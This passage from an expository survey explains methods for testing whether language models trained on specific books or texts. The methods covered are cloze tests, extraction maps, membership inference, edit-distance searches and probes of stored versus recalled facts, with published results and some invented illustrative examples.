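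The older books were mostly bestsellers, and nobody outside the companies knew which of them the models had trained on. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that quotations and online discussion of these books may have raised the scores. In their tests, Llama 2 70B reached an AUC of 0.97 on books but only 0.73 on papers from the preprint server arXiv, which developers commonly include in training data. People rarely quote ordinary research papers at length, so part of the difference may come from the bestsellers' fame. But the papers are also technical, and paraphrases of technical prose may be harder to tell from the original.

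Claude's AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.88 when ChatGPT wrote the paraphrases instead of Claude, probably because Claude was better at ruling out its own writing. An investigator should therefore avoid using the same model, or a closely related one, both to write the paraphrases and to choose between them. A model might also recognize the original by its style, since a paraphrase of a Victorian novel may sound modern. The human volunteers did worse on the older books, which counts against this explanation, but some of them were not native speakers, and a model may notice differences that they missed.

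### Masking the words that are hardest to guess

A name is a good choice for a blank because the surrounding sentence seldom reveals it. Other words can be just as hard to guess. One passage in a test by Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, tells someone that "you're basically a hexagon", and few readers would supply "hexagon" from the context. Their method looks for such words automatically:

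1. A small language model, BERT, estimates how probable each word in the passage is. The researchers chose a small model because it is less likely to have memorised the passage.
2. They select up to ten words to which BERT gives a probability below about 6 in a million. In another version, they select words for which BERT considers more than 2,000 alternatives likelier.
3. For news articles and other factual text, they also ask small chatbots to fill each blank, and discard any word that a chatbot guesses.
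4. They blank out the remaining words one at a time and ask the target model to restore them.
5. For fiction, they classify the passage as memorised if the model restores at least two words.

They tested this on 8,000 passages, about half from popular older books and half from books published in 2023, after the models' training data ended. The table gives the precision (the share of flagged passages that came from the older books) and the recall (the share of older-book passages that the test flagged). Flagging passages at random would give a precision of about 50%.

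| Model | Blanking character names: precision / recall | Blanking improbable words: precision / recall | Asking the model to continue the passage: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.2% / 75.3% | 81.9% / 61.8% | 56.8% / 63.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.1% / 47.2% | 75.8% / 11.7% | 53.3% / 69.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 75.8% / 29.6% | 64.9% / 8.5% | 53.2% / 34.7% |

Both kinds of blank were more precise than asking for a continuation, but with the two weaker models they missed most of the older passages. The method also worked less well outside fiction. The researchers compared 100 *New York Times* articles, which the newspaper says GPT-4 memorised, with 100 newer articles from CNN. With GPT-4, the most precise version of the test reached 70% precision but found only 14 of the 100 *Times* articles. With GPT-3.5, blanking improbable words was hardly better than chance, and sometimes worse.

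Ravichander and colleagues also tried DE-COP on single passages, using GPT-3.5 and 600 passages. Its precision was 58.4%, only slightly above the 51.5% that comes from flagging everything. Blanking names in the same passages gave 85.5%. These figures mean a positive DE-COP result was only about 1.3 times as likely for an older passage as for a new one, compared with about 5.5 times for the name test. DE-COP is meant to pool many passages from one book, and the researchers left the title and author out of the question, whereas Duarte and colleagues had included them. The comparison is therefore somewhat unfair to DE-COP, but its result for a single passage is still very weak evidence.

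An unusual word alone does not show that the model trained on the whole book. The "hexagon" sentence might be on thousands of web pages because readers liked it, and a model could learn the word from any of them. To find evidence of direct exposure, an investigator should search for each passage online and rely on those that nobody seems to have quoted.

### How much the full text adds

The tests so far compare books that differ in fame as well as exposure. In *Cloze Encounters*, Jia and Nagaraj (2025) tried to isolate the effect of the full text. They studied Books3, a collection of about 196,000 pirated books that Shawn Presser assembled for training language models. They gave six models the name cloze on 12,916 books, 6,349 of which were in Books3, with up to 100 blanks per book.

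Comparing the two groups directly would be misleading, because the books in the collection might be better known. Ideally, a developer would add books to the training data at random. In place of random assignment, Jia and Nagaraj used publication year. Nearly 14% of the books in Books3 come from 2013 and 2014 alone, and coverage falls sharply after 2018. So a book from 2014 is much more likely to be in the collection than one from 2022, for reasons that have little to do with the book itself. This makes publication year a possible instrumental variable, which is something that affects whether a book is in the collection and affects its score only in that way.

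The calculation has two stages. The first predicts whether a book is in Books3 from the share of the collection that appeared in the same year. In simplified form:

predicted membership = *a* + 7.7 × (Books3 titles from that year ÷ all Books3 titles)

A year that supplies 7% of the collection therefore gives a book a predicted chance of membership about 46 percentage points higher than a year that supplies 1%, since 7.7 × 0.06 = 0.46. The second stage measures how the name cloze score changes with this prediction instead of with actual membership:

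score = *c* + *d* × predicted membership

If the assumption about publication year holds, *d* is the effect of being in Books3.

| Model | Average score | Gain from Books3, in percentage points | Gain relative to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12% | 2.8 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 2.3 | 21% |
| Llama 70B | 15% | 1.3 | 9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 14% | 1.0 | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 1.1 | 7% |
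| Llama 8B | 4% | 0.1 | None detectable |

The 23% gain amounts to about three more correct names per hundred. GPT-3.5's scores varied between books with a standard deviation of 11 points, so a three-point gain can be detected across thousands of books but is almost useless for judging a single book. Meta trained its Llama models on Books3, so the result for Llama 8B is a reason to be cautious about negative findings.

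The estimates assume that publication year affects scores only through Books3. Jia and Nagaraj adjusted for the number of reviews and ratings each book had on the website Goodreads, and the results barely changed. But other pirate collections may also cover the 2010s well, and people may have written more online about books from those years. Jia and Nagaraj also took the text for the blanks from Library Genesis, which OpenAI used for GPT-3.5, so some of the comparison books outside Books3 were probably in that model's training data anyway. That would make the measured gain smaller than the true effect of training on a book.

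Jia and Nagaraj divided the books into four groups by their number of Goodreads reviews and found larger gains for less popular books. This is the study's most relevant result for separating the two routes, and it fits the idea that models learn popular books partly from accounts of them. If the web already contains thousands of discussions of a novel's characters, one more copy of the text adds little. For an obscure novel, the text may be the only place where a minor character's name appears.

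For the most popular books, however, being in Books3 appeared to lower the score, which Jia and Nagaraj call puzzling. A redundant copy should leave the score unchanged. The drop may arise because publication year is a poor instrument for this group. The most popular books include classics from long before the years that Books3 covers best, and classics score well because people quote them so often. Books from the well-covered years could then score lower than the classics for reasons unrelated to Books3.

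The legal scholar Matthew Sag objects to the study's claim that pirated books improve model "performance". In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, he argues that filling in a missing name measures memorisation and shows almost nothing about whether a model is better at summarising, translating or following instructions. He worries that courts and policymakers will take the 21–23% figure as a measure of how much pirated books are worth.

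Sag is right about this, and Jia and Nagaraj also call the test narrow. The objection does not weaken the study as evidence about exposure, because a test of training history should be sensitive to memorisation. Sag praises the name cloze as a sharp way to detect whether a model learned from a specific source, but that is too generous for a single book. The "Aragorn" answers and the high share of blanks filled by a hero's name show that a model can score points by knowing the book's world. The average gain from Books3 is also small, so much of a model's score could come from other sources.

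### Which passages the model can reproduce

The location of memorised passages within a book is more informative than an average score. Cooper and colleagues drew their 200 books from Books3, choosing half at random and half to include bestsellers, obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta. To map the passages each model had memorised, they repeated their 50-token extraction test every ten characters, or about 27,000 times for *The Great Gatsby* alone.

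The maps differ greatly even between books that the same model trained on. Passages that Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce at least once in a hundred tries covered 91% of the first *Harry Potter* book, but only 0.4% of *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel that is also in Books3. Finding so little of a book in a model therefore doesn't show that the developer didn't use it.

Toni Morrison's *Beloved* is an intermediate case. The seven largest models, from four companies, had all memorised the same two parts of the book, both of which contain famous quotations that appear many times online. Cooper and colleagues note that the models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google, whose training data is secret, may have learned these passages from other sources. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised considerably more of the book, but how much the researchers could extract depended on the length of the prompt. They could extract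 about 12.5% of the book when they supplied the 50 tokens before each passage, and nearly 80% when they supplied 800. A short prompt can therefore make a model that trained on the whole book look more like one that trained only on quotations.

Cooper and colleagues used Phi 4, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, to test what secondary exposure alone produces. According to Microsoft's technical report, the company trained it mostly on synthetic data and did not include whole copyrighted books. The researchers gave Phi 4 up to 800 tokens of the text before each passage in *We Were Eight Years in Power*, a collection of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. The model could reproduce text in only four small areas, including passages Coates quotes from the King James Bible and from Barack Obama's speech to the 2004 Democratic convention. It could not reproduce any text unique to the book. Llama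 3.1 70B, whose training data included the book, could reproduce most of it when given enough preceding text.

Books published after a model's training ended show the same pattern. One 2025 book quotes Mark Zuckerberg's Facebook posts. Llama 1 65B, which Meta released in 2023, gave a 13.5% probability to the exact continuation of a post about a rocket explosion. The model could not have trained on the book, so it had presumably learned the post from Facebook or news reports. Emily Henry's novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, also from 2025, has few such quotations. Llama 3.1 70B gave none of the novel's roughly 62,000 passages a probability above one in a quadrillion, except for the copyright notice.

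Cooper and colleagues also measured average rates, using 120,000 sequences from 12,000 randomly chosen Books3 titles. Phi 4 could reproduce fewer than 0.2% of the sequences, compared with about 0.6% for Llama 3.1 70B. These averages are weak evidence of whether a model learned the text from the books themselves or from quotations on the web. Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large as Phi 4, and larger models memorise more, so size may explain the difference. Phi 4's rate was about the same as that of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, some of which did train on Books3. Phi 4 may also have trained on out-of-copyright books, and Books3 contains some of those, so even its lower rate may not come from quotations alone.

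The map of *We Were Eight Years in Power* is better evidence. Llama 3.1 8B is smaller than Phi 4, but it trained on the book and memorised passages beyond the widely copied quotations. This suggests that size alone does not explain the difference between Phi 4 and the Llama models.

If a model can reproduce many unremarkable passages from different chapters of a book, by far the best explanation is that it trained on the book itself, because quotations in other texts would seldom cover so much of it. If it can reproduce only the famous lines, it may have trained only on accounts of the book, or it may have trained on the full text and retained little. When Cooper and colleagues do not know a model's training data, they conclude only that it contained the passages they extracted, not necessarily the whole book.

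### Why membership inference often fails

All these tests are forms of membership inference, which is usually difficult because most documents leave very little trace in the model. A model may train on a document only once or a few times among trillions of words. Partly for this reason, membership inference on large language models did little better than guessing in tests by Michael Duan and others (2024), which Ravichander and colleagues cite. Extraction can find passages that a model has memorised, but not the much larger amount of text that it trained on without memorising.

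Access to the model's probabilities helps but does not solve the problem. Ravichander and colleagues applied several methods that use them to Llama 2 70B and the same passages from fiction. Precision was between 96% and 99.5%, far better than with blanking words, but recall was only about 10%. In that test, a positive result was therefore nearly always right, but a negative result was almost no evidence that the model had not read the passage.

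Even the high precision is open to question, because the passages differed in more than whether the model had trained on them. The supposedly seen passages came from popular older books and the unseen ones from books published in 2023. Flagging every passage that contains the word "shall" would pick out more old novels than new ones without using the model at all. A method that uses the model's probabilities could benefit from the same difference, since a model may find older prose, established authors or familiar genres easier to predict even in books it never trained on. Ravichander and colleagues acknowledge the gap in dates, and Duarte and colleagues' benchmark has the same gap.

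An investigator can choose unseen books that resemble the suspect book, and can also check whether a simple program can distinguish the two groups of passages using only their text. If it can, a good score for the membership test does not show that the test detects training.

Results from a balanced benchmark also look better than they would in practice. Ravichander and colleagues flagged a passage when GPT-4 restored enough of its missing names. About 82% of the flagged passages came from older books, compared with about half of all passages, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4.7. If only one in ten of the books under investigation had been in the training data, a flag would raise the probability that a book was included from 10% to about 34%, and roughly two in three flagged passages would be false alarms.

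What counts as membership can also be unclear. If the first line of *The Salt Clerk* reached the training data only in a review, a test could correctly detect the line but wrongly indicate that the novel was in the data. To measure how well any test separates direct from secondary exposure, researchers would need to compare books that a model trained on in full with equally famous books that it encountered only through quotations and discussion. Phi 4 could roughly provide the second group, and models with public training histories could provide both.

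## Is reproduced text remembered or rebuilt?

An exact match with a text is evidence that a model retrieved the text from memory only if the model was unlikely to produce the same words another way. A model can continue a numbered list it never saw by counting, for example. But if it reproduces an unremarkable paragraph of *The Salt Clerk* word for word, it seems to have stored the paragraph. Cooper and colleagues argue in their study of 200 books that a model's parameters must encode any memorised text it outputs, because the text has nowhere else to come from. Their argument is hard to dispute when the prose is long and distinctive.

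Whether a model retrieved a text or rebuilt it matters for tracing knowledge to its origin. Retrieved text comes from a particular document or copies of it, while text rebuilt from a general pattern could come from thousands of documents.

### Recitation, reconstruction and recollection

Prashanth and colleagues sorted exact matches by their likely cause. They studied the Pythia models, a family of open models that trained on the same public data in the same order, so differences between them come from their size. They counted a training sequence as memorised if a model, given its first 32 tokens, produced the next 32 exactly. Each memorised sequence then went into one of three classes:

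- **Recitation:** the training data contains at least six copies of the sequence. Typical examples are software licences, liturgy and the standard text of web pages.
- **Reconstruction:** the sequence follows one of two templates, repeating ("Go Go Go") or counting in equal steps.
- **Recollection:** the sequence is rare and follows neither template.

Recitation and recollection are both forms of retrieval, recitation from many copies and recollection from few. The researchers set the boundary at six copies because the difference in perplexity between memorised and unmemorised text was largest there. Low perplexity was a good sign of memorisation for rarer sequences, but the difference almost vanished for heavily copied ones.

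Recitation made up most of the memorised text in every model. The share of reconstruction barely changed across model sizes, which suggests that even the smallest model could repeat and count. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.49% of memorised sequences in the 70-million-parameter model to 11.34% in the 12-billion-parameter model, so larger models seem to retrieve more text that appeared only a few times in their training data. This text is the most useful to an investigator because it has few possible sources.

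The 11.34% is probably too high, though, because the rules cover so few patterns. Most of the recollected computer code follows a template that the rules don't cover, so the model may have rebuilt it. Much of the recollected prose is legal or religious text that exists in many slightly different versions, so the passage is common even though each exact version is rare. Part of the growth in recollection could also come from larger models learning complicated templates that the rules miss. But the 32-token test leaves out any passage that a model remembers with one word changed.

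The study's finding about prompts is easier to apply. Recited and recollected sequences were more likely to be memorised if their opening words were hard to predict, but reconstructed ones were not. Prashanth and colleagues explain that an unusual opening often has only one continuation, so it works like an index entry. A predictable opening may instead start a template. Retrieval is therefore a better explanation when a model reproduces the exact paragraph that follows an odd sentence about the clerk's soup than when it reproduces the one that follows "Terms and conditions apply".

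### Completing text after its removal

A more direct test of whether a model needed a passage is to remove it and retrain the model. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, did this with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on about 34 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for about 152,000 documents. The researchers then deleted all exact copies of these 50-token sequences and trained a new model from scratch.

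After the researchers removed sequences from the training data and retrained the model, it could still complete up to 40% of them. The researchers then tried stricter filters, which also deleted text that shared only a short run of tokens with a removed sequence. When the run was set at five tokens, the filter deleted about 31% of the training data, and the retrained model still completed about 1% of the sequences.

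After exact deletion, the surviving sequences included much boilerplate, such as a genealogy site's description of each surname and a page on the phases of the moon. The researchers searched for close copies of a random sample of these sequences and found some for every one. The sequences that survived the strictest filter were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. None of the sequences they examined was distinctive prose that a model had composed without a similar source.

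We can therefore infer little about novels from the 40% figure. It is a share of sequences that the original model had already memorised, and those sequences came from the openings of web pages, where boilerplate is common. A typical paragraph of a little-known novel has no near-copies.

Liu and colleagues also tried the reverse, teaching models a text without ever showing it to them intact. They chose recent texts of about 250 tokens each, such as part of a *New York Times* article on the sprinter Noah Lyles, and created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each. In some versions, random tokens replaced many of the originals. Others had random capital letters, which change how a tokeniser divides the words. After brief training on the damaged versions, many models could reproduce the original. Even a model with half a billion parameters completed one text exactly after training on copies with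 about half the tokens replaced by random ones. Models trained on a text cut into 25-token pieces mostly failed to reproduce it.

It is hard to say whether the model remembered or rebuilt such a text. The exact wording appeared nowhere in the training data, but each damaged copy preserved part of it. The most likely explanation is that training combined the copies, much as a textual critic recovers a lost original from corrupt manuscripts. The model may therefore have rebuilt the text during training and then retrieved it during the test.

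These results make "in the training data" harder to define. Developers usually look for shared runs of text. GPT-4's developers checked for overlaps of 50 characters, and Llama 3's checked for overlaps of eight tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that no run length works well. Checking for long runs misses near-copies, while checking for short ones catches ordinary phrases, which is why the five-token filter deleted so much. A dishonest developer could also train on damaged copies of a test and truthfully report no overlap.

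Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, reply that near-copies should count as training data from the start, so by their definition a model that completes a deleted passage because it trained on a near-copy has simply memorised its training data. The two groups agree on most of the facts and disagree largely about what to call them. Either way, a completed passage shows an investigator that the model trained on that passage or something very like it, possibly in pieces, but not which file it came from. If a developer deletes the publisher's file of *The Salt Clerk* but keeps a fan's retyped copy with modern spelling, the statement "we did not train on the book" is misleading about the text, even though it is true of the publisher's file.

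### Comparing with text the model cannot have seen

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues object more strongly to concluding from the removal experiments that reproduced text is unreliable evidence of memory. They argue that reproduced text is good evidence if the model gives it a much higher probability than similar text written after the model's training ended.

One of their examples shows why the comparison is necessary. An earlier method searched for a short prompt that would make a model produce a chosen sentence, and treated success as a sign of memorisation. It worked for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take." Cooper and colleagues found that it also worked on Llama 2 13B for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after that model was trained. The method's success with Gretzky's line therefore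 doesn't show that the model memorised it, though it may well have.

They then measured how often predictable text is mistaken for memorised text. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to continue it exactly.

| Length of the continuation | Training passages completed | Rate at which the test flags unseen passages | Second rate as a share of the first |
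|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | 5% |

About a quarter of the ten-token matches are therefore no better than the model's matches on text it never saw. The 5% in the second row is an overestimate because it is based on one supposedly unseen passage that turned out to be in the training data in another form. The misquoted first line of *The Salt Clerk* has nine matching words, which is roughly the shorter match length, so it also needs a control, such as the first lines of novels published after the model's training.

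To measure memorisation of whole books, the researchers paired each older title with a newer one by the same author. They removed quotations of earlier works from the newer book, such as the lines of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" in *Sunrise on the Reaping*, which was paired with *The Hunger Games*. The highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any remaining 50-token passage became the threshold for memorisation in the older book. The thresholds fell between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, a little over half of *The Hunger Games* and just under a third of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. It had memorised almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, which was also in its training data.

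Most of this text would never appear in practice. A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce, and at a thousand a second they would last nearly seven times the age of the universe. Only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* would be likely to come out exactly within 100,000 attempts.

The 68.5% may not all be memory of the exact wording. The threshold, a probability of 10⁻²¹ over 50 tokens, is an average of about 38% per token (10^(−21/50)), far below the 87% that Cooper and colleagues required to count a passage as extractable. Thousands of web pages discuss the characters and puzzles of *The Da Vinci Code*, and a model trained only on those pages might predict the novel's sentences better than those of a new book that nobody had discussed. Passages just above the threshold could therefore be rebuilt from the gist. A fairer control would be a model that trained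 on the discussions but not the novel. Phi 4 might be one, since it could reproduce only widely copied passages from *We Were Eight Years in Power*.

Remembering only the gist of a text cannot explain the longest matches. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered nearly all of four books, including 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, from the commercial model Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

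### Measuring near misses

A test that accepts only exact matches treats a passage with one wrong comma as a complete failure. The usual remedy is edit distance (also called Levenshtein distance), the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. If each word is one token, turning "was not on it" into "was not aboard" takes two edits, replacing "on" with "aboard" and deleting "it".

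A computer finds the distance by building up from shorter pieces. Let *D*(*i*, *j*) be the fewest edits that turn the first *i* tokens of the model's output into the first *j* tokens of the source. Then

*D*(*i*, *j*) = min{*D*(*i* − 1, *j*) + 1, *D*(*i*, *j* − 1) + 1, *D*(*i* − 1, *j* − 1) + *c*}

where *c* is 0 if the two latest tokens match and 1 if they differ. The three options are to delete a token from the output, to insert one from the source, or to pair the two tokens. With no tokens on one side, the distance is the number of tokens on the other. A simple comparison of the first token with the first, the second with the second and so on would be misleading, because one extra word near the start would put everything after it out of place.

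It is harder to work out how likely a model is to produce any version within, say, five edits. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace one or two tokens of a 50-token passage. Generating samples and counting the successes can take about 100,000 samples per passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* describes a cheaper method:

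1. Give the model the 50 tokens before the passage and list its 40 likeliest next tokens.
2. Extend each partial continuation with each of its own 40 likeliest next tokens.
3. Discard any continuation that can no longer finish within five edits of the source.
4. Keep the 20 most probable continuations, and return to step 2.
5. At the 50th token, skip the cut to 20 and add up the probabilities of all the finished versions within five edits.

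The total is a minimum, since the search may have discarded some good versions, but finding it takes only about as much compute as generating 20 samples. The method works because memorised text mostly follows the model's most likely tokens. If a 50-token passage has at least a one in a thousand chance of appearing, it can depart from the most likely next token at no more than nine steps.

The researchers applied this to 13,390 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby*, which was in Llama 2's training data. The 70-billion-parameter version had at least a one in a thousand chance of reproducing each of 4,324 of them within five edits. An exact-match test would have missed 1,606 of those, more than a third. As a control, they ran the search on 10,457 passages from a book published in 2025 and found no matches. So a limit of five edits in 50 tokens is strict enough to exclude text that a model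 merely happens to predict.

### Where the small changes come from

In the examples below, all from Llama 2 70B, the search assigned the exact wording a probability of zero. The search considers only the 40 most likely tokens at each step and scores any wording that needs a less likely token as zero, so the model may still have given the exact wording some probability.

| Passage | Reference copy | Closest version from the model | Probability of that version | Total within five edits |
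|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby*, Gatsby's disappointment | "whe Daisy tumbled short" | "when Daisy tumbled short" | 0.628 | 0.863 |
| *The Great Gatsby*, Daisy's voice | "money— that" | "money—that" | 0.777 | 0.822 |
| *Winnie the Pooh*, breakfast | "honey-comb" | "honeycomb" | 0.405 | 0.643 |
| *Orlando*, a quotation from *Gulliver's Travels* | "great Man or of his Minion. I" | "great Man, or of his Minion; I" | 0.127 | 0.176 |

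In both *Gatsby* passages, the model's text is more accurate than the reference. The Books3 copy has a misprint in one and a stray space in the other, and the model produces neither. These differences come from errors in digitising the book, so the first check on any apparent mistake by the model is to compare it with a printed edition.

Tokenisation can make a mistake look larger than it is. The model's version of the *Gulliver's Travels* passage differs from the reference in three punctuation marks, yet its edit distance is five. Two of the changes are added commas, which push the last word, "Fraud", past the 50-token limit, and the missing word accounts for the other two edits. The same visible text can also divide into tokens in more than one way. Comparing the visible words and punctuation instead avoids both problems. The differences in the table remain under that comparison, so they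 must come from another copy of the text or from the model.

The researchers suggest that Llama 2 may have trained on several editions, or may have learned how wording normally varies, and they leave the question open. The change from "whe" to "when" cannot settle it, because the model could have learned "when" from clean copies of *Gatsby* or from other English text. "Honeycomb" has the same problem because it is the usual modern spelling. A change towards the more common form is weak evidence of a particular source, much weaker than a change away from it. The semicolon after "Minion" is the most promising of the four changes, since ordinary punctuation does not obviously favour it over a full stop. Virginia Woolf was quoting Jonathan Swift, so the model may have learned the sentence from an edition of Swift's book. Finding an edition with all three of the model's changes would be a good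 reason to think so.

Comparisons between model sizes support both explanations. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 could reproduce 76 *Gatsby* passages only with edits, and the 13-billion version could reproduce 31 of those exactly. The smaller model seems to have remembered those 31 incompletely, and the larger one more fully. But a one in a thousand chance is enough to count as "could reproduce", so the larger model may still usually give the edited version.

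For the typical memorised email from the energy company Enron, the exact wording accounted for 4.69% of the near-verbatim probability in the Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and 61.94% in the one with 12 billion. For *Gatsby*, the exact wording's share fell as Llama 2 grew. This difference fits the idea of competing editions, since an email usually has one wording and a classic novel has several. The evidence is not decisive, because much of the fall for *Gatsby* came from passages that only the largest model could reproduce, mostly with edits.

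Two tests would give a clearer answer. The first is to take a model with public training data and search that data for the edited wording. If a copy with that wording is there, the model may have retrieved it. If not, the change must have come from the model. The second is to train small models on a text with deliberate misprints. If a model corrects the misprints after seeing only the faulty copy, its general knowledge of English is enough to explain the corrections. If it corrects them only when the data also includes clean copies, the clean copies are responsible.

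### What different slips suggest

Larger slips may also show how a model produced a passage. The table lists a possible cause for each kind of slip. All of these causes are inferences, and only the first two rows are based on published examples.

| Slip | Process it suggests | Innocent alternative | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped or altered punctuation | Retrieval that has lost a small detail | Another edition, or a flaw in the reference copy | Examples from *Orlando* and *Gatsby*; cause inferred |
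| A synonym or similar phrase, such as "on it" for "aboard" | Retrieval, with a more common phrase filling a gap | A reviewer's misquotation or a revised edition | OLMo 2 13B wrote "Award Committee" for "Executive Committee" in a standard Wikipedia paragraph; cause inferred |
| A skipped line, after which the text continues correctly | Retrieval that lost its place between two similar phrases | An abridged edition or a faulty web copy | Inference only |
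| A jump to a similar passage elsewhere in the book | Retrieval of the wrong one of two stored continuations | A study guide that prints the two passages together | Inference only |
| Fluent invention in the right style | Reconstruction from gist and style | A stored passage that the prompt failed to bring out, or post-training that encourages paraphrase | Inference only |

Skips and jumps are plausible because a model chooses each token from the text before it. If *The Salt Clerk* uses the sentence "The bell rang twice" in chapters 2 and 9, the words after it in either chapter would be a reasonable continuation. Medieval scribes made a similar error when they looked away from the page and returned to the wrong instance of a repeated word. If this is the cause, a longer prompt that includes words found only in chapter 2 should prevent the jump. If the model still jumps, it becomes more likely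 that the model learned from a source that prints the two passages together.

When a model skips a line in a passage, an investigator can prompt it with the first few words of that line. If the model completes the line, it had stored the line but failed to retrieve it the first time. If it can't, it may have learned the passage from a copy without the line, or it may have forgotten the line. Only a search for incomplete copies would help to distinguish these two explanations.

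Invention is the hardest mistake to interpret. Sampling the passage many times helps, because a retrieved passage should keep most of its wording across samples, while an invented one should vary. But an invented scene can also come out the same way each time if it is very conventional, so the investigator needs scenes from nonexistent novels as a control.

One passage can also contain both retrieval and invention. After a wrong word, the model continues from its own altered text, which may no longer lead to the stored continuation. Anyone labeling the output should therefore mark where it first departs from the source and whether it returns, instead of giving the whole passage one label. Attention patterns, which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token, might help locate the change. Forty exact words are good evidence that the model stored them, even if the next forty are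 invented.

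## Is a missing fact absent, or stored and not recalled?

A model that gets the name of the landlady in *The Salt Clerk* wrong may never have learned it. It may also have stored "Oda" but failed to recall it when asked this particular question, or post-training may have taught it to withhold the name. A single wrong answer looks the same in all three cases. The difference matters because a model that stored "Oda" must have learned the name somewhere, most likely from the novel itself, since she is a minor character. An investigator who mistakes failed recall for ignorance might wrongly rule out that the model was trained on the novel.

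### Errors from ignorance and errors despite knowledge

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, separate the errors a model makes because it lacks the answer from those it makes although it has the answer. They put trivia questions to three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and sorted the results in two steps:

1. They asked each question six times in a plain prompt, taking the model's most likely answer once and sampling five times. If none of the six answers was right, they classed the model as ignorant. If all six were right, they classed it as knowing the answer.
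2. They asked the known questions again in altered prompts, and counted any wrong answer as an error despite knowledge.

One altered prompt told the model to be factual and precise, while another began with three wrongly answered questions. Depending on the model and prompt, 4% to 24% of the known questions now produced errors. Even the instruction to be factual caused some errors. For example, Llama 3.1 8B named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal in the plain prompt, but named the Arctic fox when told to be factual.

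An extra instruction to answer accurately, whatever was wrong with the text, corrected 9% to 51% of the errors made despite knowledge and at most 3.2% of those made from ignorance. This supports the distinction, but the sorting explains much of the difference, because the models had already answered the questions in the first group correctly six times out of six. The method also leaves out questions that a model got right one to five times, and details from little-known books may often fall into that range.

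A consistent wrong answer does not prove that the fact is absent either. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes gave a wrong answer with high certainty even though they could give the right one in response to another prompt. These errors were also more consistent across prompts than other errors. So a model that answers "Marta" in all fifty attempts may still have stored "Oda".

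### Measuring storage and recall separately

To find a stored fact that ordinary questions miss, an investigator can show the model the text from which it probably learned the fact. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) did this in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* with WikiProfile, a set of 2,150 Wikipedia facts with ten questions about each.

The model answers every question eight times, and another language model grades the answers. The question grade leaves out answers that are only partly right or too vague to judge:

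*g*(*q*) = correct answers ÷ (correct answers + incorrect answers)

A model has encoded a fact if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 for at least one of two prompts that resemble its training text. Both prompts give the Wikipedia text up to the answer, but one lets the model continue the text and the other asks for the answer.

A model counts as knowing a fact only if *g*(*q*) is above 0.5 for all four ordinary questions, which come without the surrounding text. Two direct questions ask for the item that the source mentions second, and two reverse questions ask for the item it mentions first. In each direction, one question stays close to the source's wording and the other uses everyday language.

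The researchers test knowledge both with and without thinking, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. They test encoding only without thinking, because thinking might let a model work out a fact it has not stored.

Suppose an encyclopedia contains the sentence "The lighthouse at Hallan Head is the work of the engineer Ines Farrow." The table gives invented results for this fact.

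| Prompt | Correct / incorrect without thinking | Grade | Correct / incorrect with thinking | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The article up to "the engineer", for the model to continue | 3 / 4 | 0.43 | Not tested | – |
| The same text, then a question about the engineer's name | 7 / 1 | 0.88 | Not tested | – |
| "The lighthouse at Hallan Head is the work of which engineer?" | 6 / 2 | 0.75 | 8 / 0 | 1.00 |
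| "Who designed the Hallan Head lighthouse?" | 5 / 2 | 0.71 | 7 / 1 | 0.88 |
| "Which lighthouse is the work of the engineer Ines Farrow?" | 2 / 6 | 0.25 | 6 / 2 | 0.75 |
| "What lighthouse did Ines Farrow design?" | 1 / 7 | 0.13 | 5 / 3 | 0.63 |

The model has encoded the fact, because the second prompt has a grade above 0.5. Without thinking, it fails both reverse questions, so the fact does not count as known. With thinking, it passes all four, though one more wrong answer to the last question would have lowered that grade to exactly 0.5, which is not enough to pass.

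These results give the fact one of five profiles. The table shows how often each occurred in four of the 13 models.

| Profile | Meaning | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encoded, and known without thinking | 61.6% | 72.2% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Recall with thinking | Encoded, but known only with thinking | 21.5% | 14.9% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Recall failure | Encoded, but not known even with thinking | 12.2% | 10.9% | 31.6% | 13.0% |
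| Inference without encoding | Not encoded, but known with thinking | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Encoding failure | Neither encoded nor known | 4.0% | 1.6% | 23.1% | 85.2% |

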